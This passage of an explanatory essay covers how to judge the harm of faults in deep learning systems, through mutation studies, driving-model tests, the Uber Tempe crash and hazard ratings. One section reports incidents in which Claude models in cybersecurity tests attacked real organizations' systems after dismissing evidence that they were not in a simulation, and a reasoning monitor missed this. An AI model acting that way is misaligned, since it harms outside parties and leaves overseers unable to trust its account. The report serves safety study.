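- The difference is large enough. Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation of the runs, must be at least 0.5.

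Here is an example with invented accuracies for 20 runs of each program:

| Accuracy | Runs of the original program | Runs of the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 91.0% | 2 | 0 |
| 90.5% | 4 | 2 |
| 90.0% | 8 | 4 |
| 89.5% | 4 | 8 |
| 89.0% | 2 | 4 |
| 88.5% | 0 | 2 |

A developer who trained each program once might get 89.5% from the original and 90.5% from the faulty one, and conclude that the bug had improved the model. The table lists 20 runs of each program, which give 400 possible pairs. The faulty program scores higher in 68 of them and ties in 80, so 37% of the pairs do not show that it is worse.

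Analysing all 20 runs together correctly shows that the fault meets both conditions. The averages are 90.0% and 89.5%, and the standard deviation is 0.56 points in both groups, so d is 0.5/0.56, or about 0.89. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.008.

The minimum effect size excludes differences that are real but tiny. If a fault lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points, 2,000 runs of each program would almost certainly give a significant difference, but d would be about 0.18. With 20 runs of each, the minimum hardly matters, because a difference is significant in a t-test only if the measured d is above about 0.64. A fault with a true d of 0.5 would fail the test about two times in three, so a mutation that fails it may still do damage.

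A fault can also pass the test without being serious, because the test measures how clearly the fault stands out from chance. Cohen's d compares the loss of accuracy with the ordinary variation between runs. A loss of 0.1 points gives a d of 1 and passes easily if accuracy varies by only 0.1 points, while a loss of a whole point gives a d of 0.33 and fails if accuracy varies by 3 points. The larger loss may still matter far more to users.

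Whether a defect can be detected also depends on the test data. Humbatova and colleagues give the example of a mutation that deletes part of the training data. Its effect on accuracy might be detectable on the training data once more than 5% is missing, but on a separate test set only from 25%. If 15% were missing, the fault would then be detectable on the training data but not on the test set, although the code is the same. DeepCrime uses such differences to judge test sets, since a better test set detects more of the mutations.

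### Do injected bugs behave like real ones?

Mutations are useful for predicting the effects of real faults only if the two behave alike. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested whether they do, using 86 real faults from four public collections. They mutated the repaired version of each program and checked whether the mutated models failed on the same inputs as the original faulty ones.

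They trained every model five times. For each test input, they calculated how often the faulty model was wrong when the repaired one was right. The following values are invented:

| Input | Mutation | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

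Their first measure, coupling strength, is the sum of the smaller values divided by the mutation's own sum, or 1.2/1.4 = 0.86. It is high because the real fault also causes most of the mutation's failures. The second measure, behavioural similarity, is the same sum divided by the sum of the larger values, or 1.2/3.6 = 0.33. It is much lower because the mutation has no effect on inputs C and D, where the real fault always causes an error.

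The real results had the same pattern. For most of DeepCrime's kinds of mutation, the median coupling strength was above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Tests that reveal a mutation therefore often reveal the real fault too, but the mutation poorly predicts what else the real fault breaks. Similarity was low partly because Ahmed and colleagues compared each fault with every mutation the tool could apply to the program, including mutations of a different kind. A model trained with the wrong loss function need not fail on the same inputs as one trained with missing data.

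They also tested a tool that alters a model after training, for example by shuffling some of its weights. DeepCrime's mutations take effect before training, and their median similarity to the real fault was at least as high as that tool's for 64 of the 86 faults. This fits the idea that training changes the consequences of a fault, because a network can adapt to a mistake made before training but not to one made afterwards. However, earlier studies found that mutations before training take 60 to 150 times as much computing as mutations after training.

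Neither tool imitated faults in training data well. Similarity was below 0.4 for all 19 of these faults, which included missing values, duplicates and inconsistent entries. A large share of the 60% of bugs that caused no error in the film-review study may be unrealistic in another way. Jia and colleagues used a general-purpose tool that swaps operators and numbers, and Ahmed and colleagues did not test that tool.

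Some of the real faults had no effect on accuracy. In one case, the faulty and repaired programs both classified every example correctly. In another, both programs had 100% accuracy and only the loss differed. In a third, one class was so much more common than the others that accuracy and loss were the same with and without the fault. These test sets were too easy or too unbalanced to reveal a difference in accuracy, so the faults might still cause errors on other data.

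### Does the same fault look the same in another program?

A record of a training run contains information that the code lacks, such as how the loss and the gradients changed. If a kind of fault had similar effects in every program, a tool trained on records from some programs could recognize the fault in others. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, tested this with 5,542 training records from 38 programs into which researchers had injected faults.

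A simple classifier used the first five rounds of training to predict whether the fault was in the layers, the loss function, the optimizer or the training settings. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates for the four types, was 46.9% when it had been trained on other runs of the same program. On new programs, this fell to 27.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Two existing tools, DeepFD and DEFault, scored more than 65% on familiar programs but only 32% on new ones.

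The classifier had mostly learned to recognize programs instead of faults. The same measurements could be used to identify which of the 38 programs a record came from 62% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Jahan also shuffled the fault labels within each program, so that they no longer matched the records. On a version of the task with six fault types, the classifier still scored 41%, down from 47%. It could do this because some fault types were more common in certain programs.

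The result casts doubt on whether a developer can expect a fault to do in one program what it did in another. Changes to a network's starting weights may be an example. None had a significant effect in Jahan's 38 programs, but Ahmed and colleagues found some in their own programs that passed DeepCrime's test. However, diagnosing a fault from its effects is a different task from predicting the effects of a known fault, and a better classifier might transfer better.

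Catastrophic failures were easier to recognize. The loss rose above one million in 219 runs, 211 of them during the first round of training. A classifier given data from only that round could tell these runs from stable ones in unfamiliar programs with an AUC of 0.918. Adding measurements of the loss's curvature with respect to the weights raised the AUC to 0.977. But most of these failures had already happened by the end of the round, so the classifier was mostly detecting them rather than predicting them, and it could not have done so from the code alone.

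### Faults that a rule can find

Some faults are clearly visible in the code. The last layer of a network needs an activation function and a loss function that suit the task, and a checker can compare them with a list:

| Task | Activation function of the last layer | Loss function |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a yes-or-no question | Sigmoid, which turns one score into a probability | Binary cross-entropy |
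| Choose one of several classes | Softmax, which turns several scores into probabilities that add up to 1 | Categorical cross-entropy |
| Estimate a number | None | Mean squared or mean absolute error |

Manke, Wardat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs*, built a checker called Theia on twelve rules, some of which concern the number of layers or the learning rate. On 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, Theia found 57 of 75 faults before the main training began. An older checker, NeuraLint, found 17, partly because it can't check PyTorch programs and partly because it reads only the code. For example, a sigmoid function and binary cross-entropy are a matching pair, so NeuraLint doesn't flag them, even though they are the wrong choice if the data contain ten classes. Theia requires the developer to specify the task.

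Sometimes the effect on every output can also be worked out from the code. Softmax divides e to the power of each score by the sum of these values for all the scores. If a developer uses it in a network with only one output, the result is always e^z/e^z = 1. The network answers "yes" every time, and training cannot change that. Five yes-or-no programs in the benchmark had accuracies between 49.6% and 50.0% before their last layer was repaired, which is what this mistake would produce if about half the right answers were "yes".

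Severity is easiest to judge from code when a defect makes a network always give the same answer, but even then the network's accuracy depends on the data. A network that always answers "yes" is right 50% of the time if half the cases are positive and 95% of the time if 95% are. On the second dataset, a developer could easily mistake it for a good model, even though it would get every negative case wrong.

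For most mismatches, the code is an even poorer guide to the damage. Manke and colleagues measured accuracy before and after each repair. In all six programs below, the recommended repair was to change the activation function of the last layer:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several classes | 93.84% | 94.00% | 0.16 |
| Several classes | 60.32% | 63.84% | 3.52 |
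| Yes or no | 49.86% | 76.03% | 26.17 |
| Several classes | 63.33% | 91.67% | 28.34 |
| Yes or no | 49.63% | 84.75% | 35.12 |
| Yes or no | 50.00% | 99.90% | 49.90 |

The smallest gain could easily be due to chance. The effects may be this small partly because a network with ten sigmoid outputs still produces ten scores, and the program can still choose the highest. The developers surveyed for the 2019 taxonomy also disagreed about how severe loss function faults are, and these measurements suggest they may all have been right about their own programs.

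Theia finds faults and suggests repairs, but it does not estimate how much each fault lowers accuracy. It stops training whenever a program breaks a rule, whether the learning rate is 0.011, just above the permitted maximum of 0.01, or 10. The checker is still useful, because changing an activation function takes a minute, so a developer doesn't need to know the damage first. An estimate would be more useful for a model that is already in use, because repairing it means training and testing it again.

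Tools that monitor training with rules also can't help a developer decide which fault to repair first if they give a warning in nearly every run. When Jahan applied two such tools to the injected faults, at least one of AutoTrainer's rules reported a problem in 94.2% of the records, and DeepDiagnosis reported a problem in all of them.

### When the code hides even the fault

Checkers for ordinary programming errors have trouble finding faults in machine learning libraries. In *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested five popular static detectors, which examine code without running it, on 410 known bugs in TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Mlpack. The detectors found six, or about 1.5%, though the paper gives the figure as 0.01%. An earlier study of other software found detection rates between 20% and 53%.

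These were security bugs, such as integer overflows and memory leaks, so we can't infer from the result how well the detectors would find mistakes that cause wrong outputs. But the reasons for the failures are relevant. Two of the detectors search for the names of functions known to be dangerous, and don't follow data through the program. One of the bugs they missed was in TensorFlow code that relied on an array having at least three dimensions but never checked. The code works correctly for every array that has them. To recognize the bug, a detector has to trace where the array comes from and work out that a user could supply one with fewer dimensions.

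Other bugs have causes outside the code. In *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems*, Jahan, Shah and Rahman (2024) call a bug extrinsic if it comes from a change in the environment or the requirements, or from a library that someone else maintains. They found that 40% of bugs in deep learning systems were extrinsic, almost four times the share in other software. The 40% includes many bugs that do not produce wrong outputs, such as test failures on Windows.

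In tests, four tools compared bug reports with source code and ranked the files most likely to contain each bug. Their scores were 31% to 34% lower for deep learning systems than for other software, and they did worst on bugs involving graphics chips. Only 17.65% of those bugs, apparently three out of 17, had their cause in the source code. A tool that ranks source files can't identify the cause if it is a driver or an incompatible chip.

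One bug report that Jahan and colleagues reproduce describes a wrong output of this kind. The translation program Sockeye used an MXNet function that converts positions in a list into rows and columns. In MXNet 1.3.1, the function returned the right values, but in a later version the same call returned only zeros and gave no error message. Sockeye's own code was the same before and after the update.

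## What determines the harm a wrong decision does?

Suppose a developer has found a fault and knows exactly how many extra wrong answers it causes. The developer still doesn't know how much harm they do, because that depends on what happens to the answers. For one day of use, the expected harm is

H = Σ N × e × u × c,

where the sum covers all types of error. N is the number of times a day that a situation arises, e is the share of those cases in which the model makes the error, u is the share of errors that nothing downstream corrects, and c is the average cost of an uncorrected error.

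If a car's sign reader processes 1,000 signs a day and misreads 1% of them, it makes 10 errors a day. If a map of known signs catches 90% of these, one error a day affects the driving. If the manufacturer removes the map, all 10 do, and the expected harm is ten times as great, although the network and its code have not changed.

Testers have to measure the backup's 90% catch rate on the network's own errors. A second network that reads 90% of all signs correctly may catch almost none of the first network's mistakes if both fail in fog.

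### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Two networks with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm if they confuse different signs. In this example, each network misreads 10 of 1,000 signs and the costs are invented:

| Error | Cost of one error | Errors by network A | Errors by network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign read as speed limit | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Speed limit read as stop sign | 20 | 4 | 4 |
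| One parking sign read as another | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Total cost | | 1,080 | 5,080 |

Both networks are 99% accurate, but B's errors cost almost five times as much as A's.

A developer can reduce this harm without retraining. Suppose the network must choose between "stop" and "speed limit", and gives "stop" a probability of p. Driving on has an expected harm of 1,000p, and stopping has an expected harm of 20(1 − p), so stopping is less harmful whenever p is above 20/1,020, or about 2%. Software that always picks the more likely label would drive on when p is 3%. A car that uses the 2% threshold will make more mistakes in total but do less harm, provided the network's probabilities are realistic.

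Overall accuracy can also hide where the mistakes are. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared three networks that chose driving actions from real dashboard videos. The worst was 78.0% accurate overall and the best 83.3%. On straight stretches they were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.4%, but in turns their accuracy fell to 32.4% and 50.7%.

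### When each decision changes the next picture

The formula treats each decision as a separate event, but a steering decision moves the car and so changes the next picture. Suppose two networks have the same average error because each is wrong by one degree on every decision, and each error shifts the car 2 centimetres sideways before the next decision. The network whose errors alternate between left and right keeps the car within 2 centimetres of its path, while the one that always errs to the left has the car 1.5 metres off after 75 decisions, which takes less than four seconds at 20 pictures a second.

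A test on recorded data can't show this difference, because someone else drove the car and the network's outputs don't affect the images. In a closed-loop test, the network steers a real or simulated car, so its outputs affect the images it receives next.

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering networks and tested them at several stages of training. They compared each network's mean squared error on recorded pictures with the share of simulated trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. When the pictures came only from a front camera, the correlation had a strength of only 0.39, so the error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Adding pictures from two cameras that faced partly sideways raised the correlation to 0.77. The added pictures resemble what a car sees after it has gone off course, so they test whether a network can recover.

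The researchers calculated the correlation of 0.39 after leaving out the half of the results with the largest errors on recorded data. Leaving these out usually lowers a correlation, so the link across all the networks may be stronger. But two networks with similar errors on recorded data drove very differently. One completed most of its trips, and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Average errors can miss this difference because a large error that lasts only a moment hardly changes the average.

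Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested two steering networks in 50 simulated scenarios. A network passed the recorded-data test if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

| Result | Autumn network | Chauffeur network |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
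| Passed on recorded data, failed when driving | 22 | 17 |
| Failed on recorded data, passed when driving | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

The network Autumn passed the test on recorded data in 26 scenarios but failed in 22 of them when it drove. In one scenario, a network's steering error was below one degree on every picture, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres, which the researchers attributed to small errors accumulating. Both networks had learned from real video but drove in a simulator, sometimes in snow or fog, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often they would fail on ordinary roads.

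Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) offer another explanation in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*. The earlier study averaged the error over a whole scenario, which can hide a short period of bad steering. If a network is off by half a degree for 57 seconds and by 10 degrees for the last 3, its average error is about 1 degree and it passes. The study also took the correct steering angles from an autopilot, which followed a different path and so received different images.

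Stocco and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track, and with a simulated copy of both. They looked only at the three seconds before the car left the track, and took the correct steering angles from similar-looking pictures recorded while people drove. The recorded-data and closed-loop tests then mostly agreed. Errors on recorded data can therefore be a sign of a coming failure, but a tester can identify those three seconds only after the car has left the track. This means the method helps to explain failures but can't replace closed-loop tests. The evidence on false alarms is also limited, because it comes from only four laps without a failure.

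### A better score on recorded data

Newer recorded-data tests measure danger as well as distance from a human driver's path. The main score in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, is

collisions × road × (5 × time + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)/12.

The first two factors are normally 1 but fall to 0 if the planned path causes a collision or leaves the road. "Time" measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap from other road users. A car that makes only half the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores 9.5/12, or 0.79.

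*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results on recorded data with scores from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulator. Across seven driving systems, distance from the human driver's path did not predict the driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 and the figures in its table give −0.14, but neither is statistically significant. The NAVSIM score predicted the driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

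Eight systems are too few to settle the matter. The system with the best collision score on recorded data came fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also write that the version of the driving score they used counts slow driving separately. *iPad* (2025) tested two versions of one driving system, each at 20 points in training, and found that better collision scores on recorded data went with worse driving in the simulator. This may be because cars in a recording don't react to the tested car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends using both kinds of test.

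Even a closed-loop score does not measure harm directly. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of a route that a car completes by a penalty for each violation, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without hitting anyone.

### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the car's software classified her and where it expected her to go:

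| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
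| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alarm and begins to slow the car gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it also discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It normally predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have moved about 4 metres sideways in the first three seconds, but the software could not use this movement because it kept treating her as a new object. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.

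After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. In Uber's own simulation, a later version recognized the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

The software held back braking for one second to rule out a false alarm or let the human operator take over. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, without this delay, the car could have stopped just short of the point of impact, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from that point and travelling at 43 mph, and the hardest braking the road allowed could have stopped it in about 21 metres. A second later, it had less than 4 metres left.

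But Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake. At that limit the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop, so removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The software was also designed not to brake as hard as it could when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but when a British research organization tested the same model of car with a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

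The operator, whose phone was streaming a video, looked down for about five of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely checked the videos from inside the cars.

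If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous errors and fail independently, only one dangerous error in 1,000 gets past all of them. Uber's safeguards were not independent. Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking, and its software depended on the operator to intervene, while the operator was relying on the software.

Making a model more accurate can increase harm if people then pay less attention. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. Suppose an improved network makes 5 errors a day instead of 10, but its operator now misses 40% of them instead of 10%. Uncorrected errors then rise from one a day to two.

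### Test attacks on real computers

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and had been told it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models attacked real organizations' systems. The same actions would have harmed nobody in an isolated test environment.

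The incidents involved only seven test runs, and a search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. In July, Anthropic had described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm.

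One model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real. In experiments with another model, stronger hints that the environment was real made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Isolating the tests properly would have prevented all four incidents, but Anthropic argues that a model should behave well even when other safeguards fail.

Anthropic then checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents from July. Monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning missed the most serious incident because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. A check that relies on a model's description of its situation is likely to fail when that description is wrong.

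### Rating hazards before anyone is hurt

Engineers try to estimate harm before an accident through hazard analysis. A hazard, as Khlaaf defines it, is a condition that can lead to harm, while its risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event in three ways:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are likely to be fatal.
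- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for those that make up more than 10% of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1, if at least 99% of people could avoid the harm, to C3, if fewer than 90% could.

The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 requires the strictest development process, level D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 correspond to levels C, B and A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management.

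Suppose a car might drive through stop signs in a city. A crash could kill someone (S3), and exposure is high because the car meets stop signs constantly (E4). If most drivers would notice and brake in time (C2), the total is 9. In a car without a driver, nobody inside can intervene (C3), so the total rises to 10. If the failure occurs only when snow covers the sign, which is rare (E2), the total for the driverless car is 8.

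These ratings correspond roughly to c, N and u in the formula for expected harm. Like a CVSS score, they leave out e, the model's error rate. The result determines how carefully a manufacturer should develop the system, assuming that careful development makes dangerous failures rare. Khlaaf points out that this assumption is weak for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

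All three ratings also require engineers to know how people will use the system, which is a problem for general-purpose language models. Suppose a model answers a million questions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If one question in 1,000 is about the dose of a medicine, the model gives 10 wrong doses a day. If a hospital company builds a product on the same model and one question in ten is about doses, it gives 1,000 wrong doses a day. The model's developer may not know which case is closer to how the model is actually used. Controllability is also uncertain, since a pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that a patient would not.

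Khlaaf therefore proposes that developers define an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work, and assess each intended use separately. Aviation authorities similarly approve particular aircraft designs, not aircraft in general. But Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard. In one example, a biased language model gets a likelihood of "occasional", a category that runs from one in 1,000 to one in ten, so the estimated harm could be wrong by a factor of 100 even if the category is right.

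Besides defining the domain, the analysis has to account for what happens inside it. Uber allowed its software to drive only on mapped roads in Tempe, at no more than 45 mph and not in heavy rain or snow. Its cars had driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
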